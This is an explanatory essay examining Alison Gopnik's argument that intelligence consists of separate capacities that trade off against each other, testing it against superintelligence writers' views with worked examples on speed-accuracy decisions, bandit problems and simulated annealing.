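# Trade-offs between cognitive capacities and the idea of intelligence as a single quantity

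## The claim that intelligence is many capacities

In everyday use, intelligence is whatever lets a person or an animal learn, reason, plan and solve problems. People commonly treat it as a quantity, saying that one child has more of it than another, that humans have more than chimpanzees, and that a future machine might have more than humans. Some developmental psychologists think this view is wrong, most prominently Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, a psychologist and philosopher who studies how young children learn.

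Gopnik made the objection in *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 interview in the *Los Angeles Review of Books* with her and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who works on abstraction and analogy in AI. She said that most people, including very smart people in the technology industry, have an unspoken model in which there is a "mysterious substance called intelligence", and whoever has more of it gains power and authority. According to Gopnik, cognitive scientists instead find a range of separate capacities. She said that many of these "trade off against each other", which means that a mind that excels at one will do worse at another.

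A capacity here is anything a mind or machine can do to a measurable degree, such as remembering a list, keeping attention on a task or thinking up a new hypothesis. Gopnik attacks what can be called the single-quantity view, which holds that intelligence is one thing, that minds have more or less of it, and that more of it brings more power. There is a trade-off between two capacities if improving one worsens the other when resources and design are held fixed.

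Gopnik then gave an example from large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. She said that a program can learn grammar by extracting statistical patterns, though grammar might have seemed to require a mind that builds its own models of things. This is decent evidence that capacities are separable, since a system can have fluent grammar without the other capacities people have. It isn't evidence of a trade-off, because nothing in the example suggests that good grammar makes a model worse at anything else.

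### From a theory of childhood to a denial of general intelligence

Gopnik's earlier claim was narrower. In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence* (2019), a talk for the online salon Edge, she described children as a different kind of intelligence rather than as unfinished adults. She started from life history, a species' schedule of growth, maturity, reproduction and ageing. Species with a long, protected childhood tend to learn well, and she proposed that childhood is a way of handling a conflict between exploration and exploitation. Exploration is acting or thinking to gain information, at some cost to immediate reward, and exploitation is using what one already knows to reach a goal. Executive control, the ability to hold a goal, focus attention and suppress impulses, helps an adult get things done, but she said it could be a defect in a creature trying to gather as much information as it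 can.

In that talk, she did not deny that intelligence comes in amounts. She said that long childhoods go with "higher levels of intelligence", though she hedged that this was what people "perhaps anthropomorphically" think of as intelligence. She came to deny it gradually in later work. In *The Many Minds of the Octopus*, a *Wall Street Journal* column of April 2021, she wrote that it is "very difficult" to design a single system that is good at both exploring and exploiting. In a 2022 column, she wrote that intelligence is the wrong category for language models, which she compared to libraries and print. In *Three Ages and Three Intelligences*, a 2023 talk at New York University, she added care as a third term alongside exploring and exploiting.

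By autumn 2025 she was describing care as "empowerment", meaning that older people strengthen others by looking after them and teaching them. Descriptions of her lectures also named the view she opposed. The Bay Area Science (2025) notice for her 28 October lecture contrasts the several intelligences with a common model that has a "single measure of intelligence, often called AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The abstract of the University of Melbourne's *Pip Pattison Oration* and the description of *Three Ages and Three Intelligences* (2026), a lecture released by University of California Television, open with the same contrast. The bluntest wording, from a lecture in the Santa Fe Institute's 2025 series that the institute at one point postponed, is that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", artificial or natural, and that human life history accommodates "intrinsic trade-offs".

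Gopnik has also varied how strongly she states the conflict. "Very difficult" describes an engineering problem that a better engineer might solve. On Mindscape, the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, she said of the two ways of searching for a solution, "You can't do both at the same time," which is closer to saying that it is impossible. Much of the argument depends on which of these claims she can establish.

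### Who holds the single-quantity view

Gopnik attributes the view to a model people hold but don't state, which makes it hard to check. But writers on machine superintelligence have stated something like it in print.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Describing human intelligence as left behind treats intelligence as a scale on which machines can be ahead of humans.

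Yet Good's definition refers to activities, in the plural, and the intelligence explosion depends most directly on one of them, machine design. Good also compared computers and humans on separate capacities, giving the machine the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and man the advantage in imagination. He called the machine the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He saw a danger there, but he did not claim that intelligence automatically brings power, or state a law that power rises with intelligence.

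The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a similar definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where the word means a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain that people care about. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* emphasizes the range of domains, because a program that beats everyone at chess but can do little else does not qualify. Bostrom also allows for a collective superintelligence, which the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips any existing system across many general domains. This idea makes sense without a single mental substance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and his co-editors went further in *Superintelligent* (last updated in 2016). They grade a machine separately in each domain, from "optimal"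 down to "subhuman", and reserve the word superintelligence for a machine with top grades in all of them.

The general entry on superintelligence on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, links intelligence to power most plainly, and its two-step argument contains nearly all of the single-quantity view. The entry calls intelligence the distinctive trait that enabled humans to build a civilization and become the dominant species, and infers that the arrival of much smarter agents would arguably be the most significant event in human history.

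So Gopnik is criticising a view that people do hold, but her description fits the inference about dominance better than it fits the definitions, which are about breadth. Likewise, "general" in artificial general intelligence usually means that a system can do many kinds of task, not that one measure explains how well it does them. Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky do have to assume that a single system, or a single organised collection of systems, could be far better than humans at nearly everything at once. Trade-offs between capacities might threaten that assumption, but the mere existence of many capacities does not.

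### The argument in five steps

Gopnik makes her case in talks and interviews, where the parts come in varying order. Laid out in sequence, it runs:

1. Intelligence comprises distinct capacities.
2. Some of these capacities trade off against each other.
3. The conflict lies in how minds work and is not merely a shortage of resources.
4. So no single quantity underlies intelligence.
5. So more intelligence is not simply more power.

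Plurality, the claim in step 1, is easy to accept. Playing the piano and speaking Portuguese are distinct skills, and a pianist can learn Portuguese without playing any worse. Suppose one mind scores 5 on each of two capacities and another scores 9 on each. We can rank the second mind higher without believing that a common substance underlies both capacities. Plurality prevents a ranking only when each mind is ahead on a different capacity. If one scores 9 and 3 and the other scores 3 and 9, we can't rank them until somebody decides how much each capacity counts. A believer in superintelligence can accept all of this and reply that the machine will score 9 on every capacity.

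A trade-off is a stronger claim because it limits which combinations are possible. A photographer who lengthens the exposure gathers more light but blurs whatever is moving, and no setting on the same camera in the same dim room avoids that choice. If exploration and exploitation are related like that, then a given design of mind may be unable to reach 9 on both, however well it is tuned.

Gopnik explains why they might be using the idea of search temperature from computer science, which is how readily a search moves to options that look worse or less likely than the current one. A low-temperature search makes small changes to the best solution so far and keeps the improvements. This is efficient, but it will never find a much better solution that is very different from the current one. A high-temperature search makes larger jumps and may find that solution, but it wastes a lot of time on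 useless ones. On Mindscape, she compared this contrast to John Locke's distinction between wit, which produces many ideas, and judgment, which picks out the good ones.

Even if this is right, it is only one trade-off, and the 2024 statement was about "many". Her lectures add care as a third capacity in tension with the other two, but the list is still short. It is also unclear how widely a trade-off applies. After her 2019 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers objected that the shift from exploring to exploiting must differ from domain to domain, since people pass through a sensitive period for language early and one for music much later. He asked whether children are the conservative ones on some matters, and Gopnik agreed, saying that children want no variability at all in their parents. A person may then be exploratory about one thing and set in their ways about another, which makes it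 hard to classify whole minds as explorers or exploiters.

Step 3 is meant to rule out the reading that the trade-off is only a shortage of time. Gopnik thinks that even with extra hours, one search could not stay close to the best known option and roam far from it at the same moment. She thinks this makes her case different from that of a student who spends every evening on French and has none left for mathematics. A longer day would solve the student's problem, and nobody would draw conclusions about the nature of mind from it.

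The qualification "at the same moment" matters, because Gopnik's own column on the octopus describes ways around the conflict between exploring and exploiting. Many birds and mammals explore when young and exploit when grown. Bees send out scouts to explore while workers exploit, so the hive as a whole does both at once. An octopus, she speculated, may let its arms explore until the brain takes charge. The conflict therefore seems to apply to a single search at a single time, and a system with several stages or parts can avoid at least some of it. Resources matter here too, because somebody has to feed the young and the scouts. Gopnik remarked in 2019 that a creature with plenty of resources can explore more.

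The computer scientist Daniel Hillis pressed the point about design in the same discussion. He said that human parents pass knowledge to their children clumsily, whereas a machine could in some sense be born with all the experience of earlier machines, and he asked whether this wouldn't radically change the schedule on which it should explore. Gopnik replied that a machine that inherited everything without loss or noise would be worse off, because the extra information might narrow the range of new solutions it searched. Hillis was not persuaded, and Gopnik said she would like computer scientists to work out what to expect. In 2019, she considered it unsettled whether the conflict holds for any mind or mainly for animals that have to grow up.

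Trade-offs alone are not enough to infer step 4. A household cannot spend the same pound on both food and travel, yet rich households spend more on both than poor ones do. Similarly, each mind might face trade-offs while minds also differed in some common quantity that set how much each had to allocate. Whether human minds differ in this way is an empirical question. The main evidence that they do is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

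Gopnik addressed this most directly in *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an interview recorded with the economist Tyler Cowen in October 2025. She compared general intelligence to life, which nineteenth-century researchers expected to be one simple thing but turned out to be many different processes. She said that IQ tests mostly measure how well people do at school, and that doing well at school is in many respects in tension with exploring. She predicted that someone who holds prior beliefs loosely and gives more weight to new evidence would probably do worse on an IQ test.

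Cowen answered that openness, the personality trait that covers curiosity and interest in new ideas, is positively correlated with IQ. This is awkward for Gopnik, because openness is roughly the trait one would expect exploratory adults to have. She replied that personality researchers make the same mistake of treating a loose description as a real thing, and that work on children's learning has little to do with IQ. Her criticism of the measures may be fair, but it does not explain the correlation, and her reply is odd alongside a prediction about IQ scores.

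Step 5 requires a premise about power that one could accept or reject regardless of one's view of step 4. Even if intelligence is a single quantity, it need not bring power, since a brilliant prisoner is still in prison. If intelligence is many capacities, power might depend on only a few of them. Gopnik classes the pursuit of goals and resources under exploitation, so a machine that was superb at exploitation but poor at exploration could be powerful without being intelligent all round.

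She also supports step 5 with evidence from evolution. In the 2024 interview she said that more intelligent animals are more cooperative, with more social bonds and more individuals caring for the young. Here too she ranks species by intelligence, as most people do outside debates about the concept. In her view, an intelligent system usually tries to maintain homeostasis, a stable condition in which it can survive. Even a brine shrimp wants enough food to live and has no plan to acquire all the krill in the ocean. This is evidence about what intelligent creatures try to get, not about how much they could get if they tried. Cooperation can also help a species dominate others, and it is plausibly a large part of how humans came to do so.

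Gopnik does not think that AI is harmless, either. In a Los Angeles talk described by the John Templeton Foundation, she rejected the story of a superintelligent agent that takes over the world because it is smarter than everyone in Silicon Valley. Several listeners said afterwards that she might be underestimating the risks of AI systems that influence life-and-death decisions. She answered that she did not mean to minimise the stakes, and that technologies such as print had transformed whole societies. She said the story of the runaway machine distracts from the real worries, which she wants regulation to address.

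## What makes two capacities trade off

Gopnik's argument depends on real trade-offs, and several other relations between capacities look like them. When a system's resources and design are fixed, different tunings of the system give different pairs of scores on two capacities, A and B. The trade-off curve shows, for each level of A, the highest B the system can reach without letting A drop below that level. A and B trade off wherever this curve slopes downward, because there the system can gain more A only by giving up some B. The steeper the slope, the more B the system loses for a given gain in A.

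A system has to give up some of one capacity to gain more of another only when it is already doing as well as its design allows. A cyclist with half-flat tyres can ride both faster and farther by pumping them up, even though speed and distance conflict for any cyclist whose bike is in good order. A better design may also allow more of both capacities. *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* (Naefgen and Gaschler, 2022) cites an observation that aircraft inspectors can become both faster and more accurate when employers give them well-defined boundaries for the area they have to search. Inspectors given these boundaries will presumably still miss more faults when they hurry.

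When two capacities are independent, such as playing the piano and speaking Portuguese, a system can reach its maximum in both. If we plot the best attainable level of one against the level of the other, the curve stays flat until the other reaches its maximum.

An uneven profile can be hard to tell from a trade-off. If someone reads superbly and draws badly, we can't infer from this alone that drawing better would make them read worse. We would have evidence of a trade-off if drawing lessons made their reading worse. Gopnik's example of the language model shows only an uneven profile.

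Building a capacity also takes resources. *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* (Del Giudice and Crespi, 2018) cites estimates that the human brain takes about 20% of the body's resting energy use in adults and up to 65% in children. But this energy use makes two mental capacities trade off only if both draw on the same supply and none of it is left over. Learning to swim takes months, for example, but it doesn't leave the swimmer worse at arithmetic.

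### Where the conflict comes from

Some trade-offs arise because two activities draw on the same limited supply, such as time, energy, memory or attention. A student with a badly written textbook has to use some attention to work out what the sentences mean, which leaves less for the subject itself. Having more attention available would ease this trade-off, as would a clearer textbook.

Other trade-offs arise because a single setting cannot take two values at once. Del Giudice and Crespi give the example of a thermostat's gain, which is how strongly the thermostat reacts when the room departs from the chosen temperature. With a high gain, it cancels slow changes very well, such as a house cooling overnight. But if somebody switches another heater on and off every few minutes, it overreacts and the temperature swings wildly. Engineers can prove that, in this kind of feedback control, each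 improvement in stability against slow disturbances brings an equal loss against fast ones, even with a more powerful boiler.

Adding a second mechanism with a different setting sometimes eases a trade-off. According to Del Giudice and Crespi, mammals have a fast but inaccurate circuit for detecting predators, which runs through the amygdala, and a slow but accurate one that relies on the cortex. The animal then has the new, though perhaps smaller, problem of deciding between them when they disagree.

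The human brain may have a setting of this kind at a much larger scale. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) analysed resting brain scans of 991 healthy young adults in *Segregation, integration, and balance of large-scale resting brain networks*. They measured segregation, meaning how far regions work in separate groups, and integration, meaning how far the whole brain works together. In their simulations, stronger coupling between regions raised integration and lowered segregation. People whose brains leaned towards segregation tended to have different cognitive strengths from people whose brains leaned towards integration. This suggests a trade-off, but because the comparison is between people, it doesn't show that any one person would lose an ability by shifting from one towards the other. Wang and colleagues also found that the most balanced brains switched most often between the two states,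 which is another way to get around a setting that can have only one value at a time.

The last source of trade-offs is an early commitment that limits later options. People who practise driving until it is automatic do it quickly and with little attention, but they find it hard to adjust when they move to a country where traffic keeps to the other side. They could have committed later or practised on both sides, and they can still undo the habit with some effort. Extra attention or a second mechanism would not quite solve the problem.

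Gopnik claims that exploring and exploiting conflict by their nature, which amounts to claiming that they depend on a single setting. If so, more resources would ease the conflict only indirectly, by providing a second mechanism, as in her example of bees, or by allowing time to alternate between the two, as in a long childhood.

### Four properties that pull against each other

Researchers in several fields have studied cognitive trade-offs, mostly without using one another's work. Marco Del Giudice, a psychologist, and Bernard Crespi, an evolutionary biologist, tried to bring these trade-offs into one framework. They start from four properties of any natural or artificial system with a function. Performance is the ability to produce the intended result, and efficiency is doing so with few resources, including time. Robustness is the ability to keep performing despite noise or damage, and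 flexibility is the ability to do so across a broad range of inputs, including new ones. Any two of these properties can conflict, and so can different aspects of efficiency or of robustness.

| What conflicts | An example from Del Giudice and Crespi |
|---|---|
| Efficiency and performance | Faster answers contain more mistakes |
| Efficiency and robustness | Backup parts cost energy and material |
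| Efficiency and flexibility | A learner that builds a model of its world adapts quickly to change but needs more time and memory |
| Performance and robustness | A statistical model that fits its data very closely is more easily misled by noise |
| Performance and flexibility | A specialist animal makes better foraging decisions in its own niche than a generalist does |
| Robustness and flexibility | A memory that resists interference is harder to update |
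| Two aspects of efficiency | Storing earlier results saves time but takes up memory |
| Two aspects of robustness | Protection against one disturbance creates a weakness to another |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. Speed and accuracy conflict in many species and tasks, while support for the specialist's advantage comes mainly from studies of insects, and some insect studies found no advantage. Del Giudice and Crespi chose the four properties after surveying biology and engineering. They acknowledge that the list may be incomplete and that the boundaries between the properties are sometimes unclear.

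The framework gives good support to Gopnik's claim that trade-offs are everywhere in cognition, but less to the rest of Gopnik's argument. The four properties describe how well a system does one job, whereas Gopnik mostly discusses different jobs, such as looking after a child and finding a new hypothesis. Del Giudice and Crespi say their framework does not directly cover conflicts between systems that have competing functions and no shared standard of performance. Their example is the proposed conflict between reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people's minds, which they think needs further theory.

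Half of the rows in the table also involve efficiency, so they are at least partly about resources. Del Giudice and Crespi put the trade-off between exploring and exploiting in the first row because they think the main drawback of exploring is the time it takes. Their reasoning makes it harder to argue that this trade-off is about more than scarcity.

Extra resources can sometimes loosen even the trade-offs in rows that don't include efficiency. A statistician facing the trade-off in the fourth row can fit many models that each follow the data too closely in a different way, then average their predictions. The individual errors tend to cancel, so the average can be both accurate and resistant to noise, though this takes more computing time and memory. Similarly, Del Giudice and Crespi report a mathematical analysis of genetic networks in which a centralised network can be both very flexible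 and very robust, provided that it runs slowly. A trade-off between two properties may therefore be strict at one level of resources and much looser at another. This seems to me the hardest problem for the argument from trade-offs, because people who believe in superintelligence usually expect the machine to have plenty of resources.

### Speed and accuracy, worked through

Suppose someone watches a cloud of dots on a screen, most of them moving at random, and has to say whether the rest are moving left or right. Each instant provides a little unreliable evidence. In *The Drift Diffusion Model*, Krajbich (2026) compares the drift-diffusion model to a tug-of-war. In the model, the viewer keeps a running total of the evidence for one answer minus the evidence for the other. The viewer gives one answer if the total reaches an upper boundary, +a, and the other if it reaches a lower boundary,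 −a. The drift, v, is the average rate at which the total moves towards the correct boundary. Noise also moves the total at random, sometimes over the wrong boundary.

Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give formulas for the error rate and the average decision time. With the noise set to 1, they become:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(va)

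Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as va grows. The decision time is in arbitrary units and excludes the time spent taking in the picture and pressing the button.

| Drift v | Boundary a | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

With the drift v at 1, doubling the boundary a raises accuracy from 73% to 88% but more than triples the decision time. The viewer waits for more evidence, so random errors have longer to average out. Doubling the drift instead raises accuracy by the same amount and makes the decision slightly faster. The same system therefore has a setting, a, that trades speed for accuracy and a quality, v, that improves both.

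Combining the two formulas to eliminate a gives the trade-off curve. For an accuracy of p, the mean time is (1/v²) × (p − ½) × ln(p / (1 − p)). The time grows without limit as p approaches 1, so no viewer with noisy evidence can be perfectly accurate. At any given accuracy, doubling v cuts the time to a quarter. Bogacz and colleagues show that the model makes the fastest possible decisions for a given accuracy, so under its assumptions no other strategy could improve on this curve.

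The best place on the curve depends on the task. Suppose v is 1 and a pause of 1 unit follows each decision. The hasty viewer in the first row of the table gets about 0.59 correct answers per unit of time, and the careful viewer in the second row gets 0.50. If the pause lasts 5 units, the careful viewer does better, getting 0.153 to the hasty viewer's 0.140, so neither is the better decision-maker in general. But a viewer with v at 2 can beat both with either pause by choosing a suitable boundary.

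Minds that all face trade-offs can still differ in drift (v), just as households that all face trade-offs in spending can differ in income. Someone who believes in a general quantity of intelligence can say that it resembles v, and that evidence about a does not bear on it. We can rule out an overall ranking of two systems only if their curves cross, so that each system does better than the other at one end, however well both are tuned. The curves for v = 1 and v = 2 never cross, but the curves for children and adults should if Gopnik is right about them.

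The model doesn't establish a general quantity either. Krajbich explains that drift (v) reflects both the decision-maker's ability and how easy the options are to tell apart, so the same person has a different drift for each task. The mathematics doesn't imply that a person with a high drift for moving dots will also have one for words.

### What correlations can reveal

Capacities that trade off are often not negatively correlated across people, meaning that people who are good at one don't tend to be bad at the other. For example, if we test two viewers from the table, one with v at 1 and the other with v at 2, once each with the boundary at 0.5 and once with it at 1, each viewer is more accurate in the slower session. But averaged over both sessions, the first viewer is 81% correct and takes 0.50 units of time, while the second is 93% correct and takes 0.34, so the faster viewer is also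 more accurate.

The relation within each viewer is a within-person correlation, which measures whether two scores rise together across occasions. The relation across viewers is a between-person correlation. Naefgen and Gaschler illustrate the difference with a typing example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. Good typists are both quick and accurate, so faster typists tend to make fewer errors. But when any one typist speeds up, they make more errors.

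Del Giudice and Crespi describe a similar puzzle about energy. Neurons use more energy to send signals more accurately, yet people with higher IQ scores tend to use less energy in the brain on fairly easy tasks. This is probably because their nerve fibres are in better condition and carry signals more accurately with less energy. The trade-off still exists within each brain, but differences in fibre quality between people hide it. A third factor might also change the shape of the trade-off curve and make the conflict milder. For most of their examples, Del Giudice and Crespi think the evidence cannot yet distinguish this from a simple outward shift of the curve.

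Naefgen and Gaschler turn the distinction into a test in which the same people do two tasks on many occasions. If a person's scores tend to move in opposite directions, the tasks probably compete for a limited resource. If the scores rise and fall together, the tasks probably share a factor that neither uses up, such as motivation, sleep or a strategy that helps with both.

To illustrate the second pattern, they cite a study by Annette Brose and colleagues, who followed working memory, control of attention and mood in 101 young adults over 100 sessions. Working memory is the ability to hold and update information briefly. On days when people's working memory was worse, their mood was also worse and they had less control over their attention. The correlations were positive both within and between persons. This counts against the simple idea that attention and working memory compete from day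 to day. However, a bad night's sleep could worsen all three, and we could infer little from that about the structure of intelligence.

Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, tested a wider set of abilities, also in 101 young adults. The participants worked on nine tasks of perceptual speed, memory for events and working memory on 100 occasions over about six months. The g factor, a single statistical factor that summarises how far scores on different tests rise together, was much less prominent within persons than between them. The pattern of correlations differed a lot from person to person.

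Performance on different tasks is less strongly related within a person from day to day than it is between people, which is a problem for anyone who reads the g factor as a description of how each individual mind works. But the relation within a person is still positive, and evidence of a trade-off would require a negative one. Schmiedek and colleagues point out that genetic differences exist between people but not within them, so a stable cause could make some people better at everything without affecting their daily ups and downs. Their speed tasks couldn't have revealed a trade-off between speed and accuracy anyway, because the score, correct responses per minute, combines the two.

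The same problem limits the test that Naefgen and Gaschler propose. As they acknowledge, it can detect a common factor only if the factor fluctuates within a person. The test also assumes that the supply of the resource stays roughly fixed during the study. If people have more of it on some days, both scores may rise together even though the tasks compete for it. The sign of the correlation also depends on the scoring, because counting errors instead of correct answers on one task reverses it. The two explanations can both be true. People may have to choose between staying on one task and switching flexibly among several, and may also differ in how well they time that choice.

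Experiments avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers can pay people to answer faster and see whether accuracy falls, instead of waiting for their speed to vary on its own. But a negative correlation, even one from an experiment, does not show what causes the conflict. Naefgen and Gaschler use "resource" broadly, to include a control setting that can take only one value at a time. Gopnik needs to distinguish that case from ordinary scarcity, and to do so an experimenter would have to increase the supply of time or attention and see whether the conflict remained. Early commitments are even harder to study this way, because a choice made in childhood does not vary between sessions.

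## Exploring and exploiting

The conflict between exploring and exploiting is clearest when someone has to keep choosing between an option they know well and one they don't. Mathematicians study this choice as a bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. The player pulls one arm at a time, sees only what that arm pays, and wants to win as much as possible overall.

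Suppose there are two arms. The player knows that the old arm pays £1 on 60% of pulls. The new arm also pays out £1 at a time, but its rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every rate equally likely. It pays 50p a pull on average, so trying it once costs 10p on average compared with pulling the old arm again.

In return, the player learns about the new arm: the best estimate of its rate rises to two-thirds after a win and falls to one-third after a loss. The player goes back to the old arm after a loss, but after a win stays with the new one and can expect about 67p a pull instead of 60p. Since the chance of a win is one half, the trial adds about 3.3p, on average, to every later pull.

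| Pulls left, including the trial | Cost now | Expected gain later | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10p | 0p | −10p |
| 2 | 10p | 3.3p | −6.7p |
| 4 | 10p | 10p | 0p |
| 10 | 10p | 30p | +20p |

The new arm is the same in every row, and only the time left to use the information differs. The figures for longer games are slightly too low because a player who wins at first can still switch back after some losses.

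A player with many pulls left should give up a lot to try something new. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, model medical treatments as arms and patients as pulls. They calculate how high an old treatment's success rate must be before a new one is no longer worth trying on the next patient. The threshold is 50% with one patient left, 81% with 40 and 86% with 80. So a doctor who has 80 patients to treat, knows nothing about the new treatment and cares only about the total number of cures should try it even if the old one cures 85% of people.

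The choice also depends on what the player already knows. With 80 patients left, the same method ranks a treatment with one success and two failures above one with five successes and five failures, even though the best estimate of the success rate is 40% for the first and 50% for the second. With 40 patients left, it ranks the better-known treatment slightly higher.

### Random and directed exploration

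People explore in two different ways. In random exploration, their choices are noisy, so they sometimes pick an option that looks worse. In directed exploration, they deliberately pick the option they know less about.

*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) separated directed from random exploration with a game called the Horizon Task. The experimenters dictate the first four choices between two slot machines, and the player then makes either one free choice or six. In some games the player has seen one machine once and the other three times, so choosing the less familiar machine brings more information. In other games the player has seen each machine twice, so neither choice is more informative, and choosing the machine with the lower average payout reflects noise. People sought more information and chose more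 noisily when they had six free choices than when they had one.

Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, fitted a model with a separate term for each kind of exploration. Leaving out any preference for the left or right machine, the probability of choosing the less familiar one is:

1 / (1 + exp(−(R + A) / σ))

Here R is how many more points the less familiar machine seems to give than the other, A is a bonus for information and σ is the decision noise. Suppose the less familiar machine looks 4 points worse (R = −4) and σ is 4. With no bonus, the player chooses it 27% of the time. Doubling the noise raises this to 38%, while adding a bonus of 8 points at the original noise level raises it to 73%. Noise makes the player more likely to choose any option that looks worse, even when there is nothing to learn from it, whereas the bonus favours only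 informative options.

Zajkowski and colleagues then used magnetic stimulation to inhibit the right frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain. In games with six free choices, the information bonus fell by about 5 points, but they found no effect on random exploration. The two kinds of exploration therefore seem to rely on at least partly different brain systems. This complicates Gopnik's contrast between exploration and executive control, because executive control also depends on the front of the brain. If executive control limits exploration, it may mainly limit random exploration.

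### Search temperature

The same problem arises when people search for ideas. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) points out that nobody looking for a cause can compare every possible hypothesis. A low-temperature search can get stuck at a local optimum, an option better than everything near it but worse than something farther away. In *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, a column for psychologists, Gopnik gives the example of early computers, whose engineers could have gone on improving typed commands indefinitely without arriving at the mouse.

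The idea of search temperature comes from simulated annealing, a method based on the physics of cooling solids (Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi, 1983, *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*). At each step, a program proposes a small random change to the current solution. Under the Metropolis rule, which also comes from physics, the program always accepts a change that improves the solution, and it accepts one that makes the solution worse by d with probability exp(−d/T), where T is the temperature. If d is 2, the probability is 0.37 at T = 2 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. The temperature has much the same role here as σ has in the slot-machine game.

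A small landscape has five positions in a row, with heights 4, 6, 4, 9 and 4. The program starts its search on the lower peak, at height 6. At each step it proposes a move one place left or right, with equal probability, and stays put if the move would leave the row. To reach the higher peak, it first has to accept a drop of 2.

| Temperature | Chance of accepting a drop of 2 | Average steps from lower to higher peak | Long-run share of time on higher peak |
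|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 17 | 68% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 36 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 224 | Over 99% |

A cold search gets stuck, taking an average of 224 steps to reach the higher peak at T = 0.5 and about two billion at T = 0.1. A hot search gets there quickly but doesn't stay. At T = 2, it leaves the higher peak after about 12 steps on average and spends about a third of its time somewhere worse.

Starting at a high temperature and cooling later gives much of the benefit of both, but the speed of cooling matters. If the search runs for a long time at T = 2 and then drops straight to almost zero, it ends on the higher peak about 76% of the time and gets stuck on the lower one otherwise. Adding a few hundred steps at T = 1 before the final drop raises this to about 94%. At that temperature the search can still escape from the lower peak fairly easily, but it seldom leaves the higher one for long.

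Gopnik gives two reasons for exploring first: learners know least at the beginning, and they have the most time left to use what they find. The second reason is also why the new arm was worth trying in a long game. But learners can switch more than once. Gopnik notes that some of the best computing techniques cycle repeatedly between exploring and exploiting, and she said on Conversations with Tyler that scientists always go back and forth between the two.

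Programmers can also run hot and cold copies of a search side by side and let them swap positions, so that the hot copies find distant peaks and the cold ones climb them. This takes more computing, but the system as a whole can keep exploring while it exploits.

### Is the conflict between capacities?

A player can't pull the new arm and the old one at the same moment. This conflict between actions doesn't imply that any capacities conflict. A person can't eat dinner at two restaurants at once, but may be very good at judging both when to try a new place and when to go back to an old favourite.

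For one class of bandit problems, the best strategy is always to pull the arm with the highest Gittins index, a number that the statistician John Gittins showed how to assign to each arm in the 1970s. An arm's index is the payoff that a sure alternative would need to offer to make the player indifferent between taking it and continuing with the arm. For a game that never ends and in which each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, Villar and colleagues put the index of an untried arm at 0.87. This is higher than the arm's expected payoff of 0.5 on the next pull because the index includes the value of what the player might learn.

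*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example, given here in pounds, in which this rule beats a more obvious one. A player has found £10 in an open box and can pay £1 to open either of two others, but may keep only one prize. Box 1 has a 50% chance of containing £14, box 2 has a 20% chance of containing £18, and each is otherwise empty. Someone who thinks only one step ahead opens box 1, because after the fee it improves on the £10 by £1 on average, compared with 60p for box 2.

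But the index of box 1 is £12 and that of box 2 is £13. At £13, a 20% chance of gaining another £5 is worth exactly the £1 fee. Opening box 2 first is better, as long as the player goes on to box 1 if box 2 is empty. This earns £11.40 on average, against £11.30 for the opposite order.

Players who follow the index never have to decide whether they are exploring or exploiting. They need only one competence, working out the index, and getting better at it improves both their exploring and their exploiting. This is a serious objection to Gopnik's argument, because the standard example of the trade-off has a solution in which capacities don't conflict.

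One reply is that the rule's conditions rarely hold. Villar and colleagues list several, including that an arm must not change while nobody is playing it and that the game must never end. But a restaurant may change its chef while we eat elsewhere, and a clinical trial has a limited number of patients. Scully and Terenin add that the rule can fail when opening one box gives information about another, or when the player can take a box without looking inside. They call the theorem "rather fragile", but they also describe problems outside its conditions where rules based on the index still do very well. Losing the guarantee therefore doesn't show that good players need two conflicting competences instead of one.

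A second reply is that realistic problems are intractable. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions* argues in its introduction that an optimal decision would require averaging over all possible futures, which no brain could do. The number of calculations grows quickly even in simple cases. For three treatments and 100 patients, the formulas that Villar and colleagues give imply about 1.1 billion calculations by the general method, but only 4,851 with the Gittins index. Where the index doesn't apply, people have to rely on shortcuts, such as adding some randomness to their choices or favoring options that would give them more information.

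A shortcut that helps people explore may make them worse at exploiting. Noise in decisions, for example, has no benefit when only one choice remains. But the adults Wilson and colleagues tested adjusted both noise and information seeking to the number of choices they had left. If people can make these adjustments from one game to the next, a shortcut that helps them explore need not make them worse at exploiting.

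### When learning and earning are separate goals

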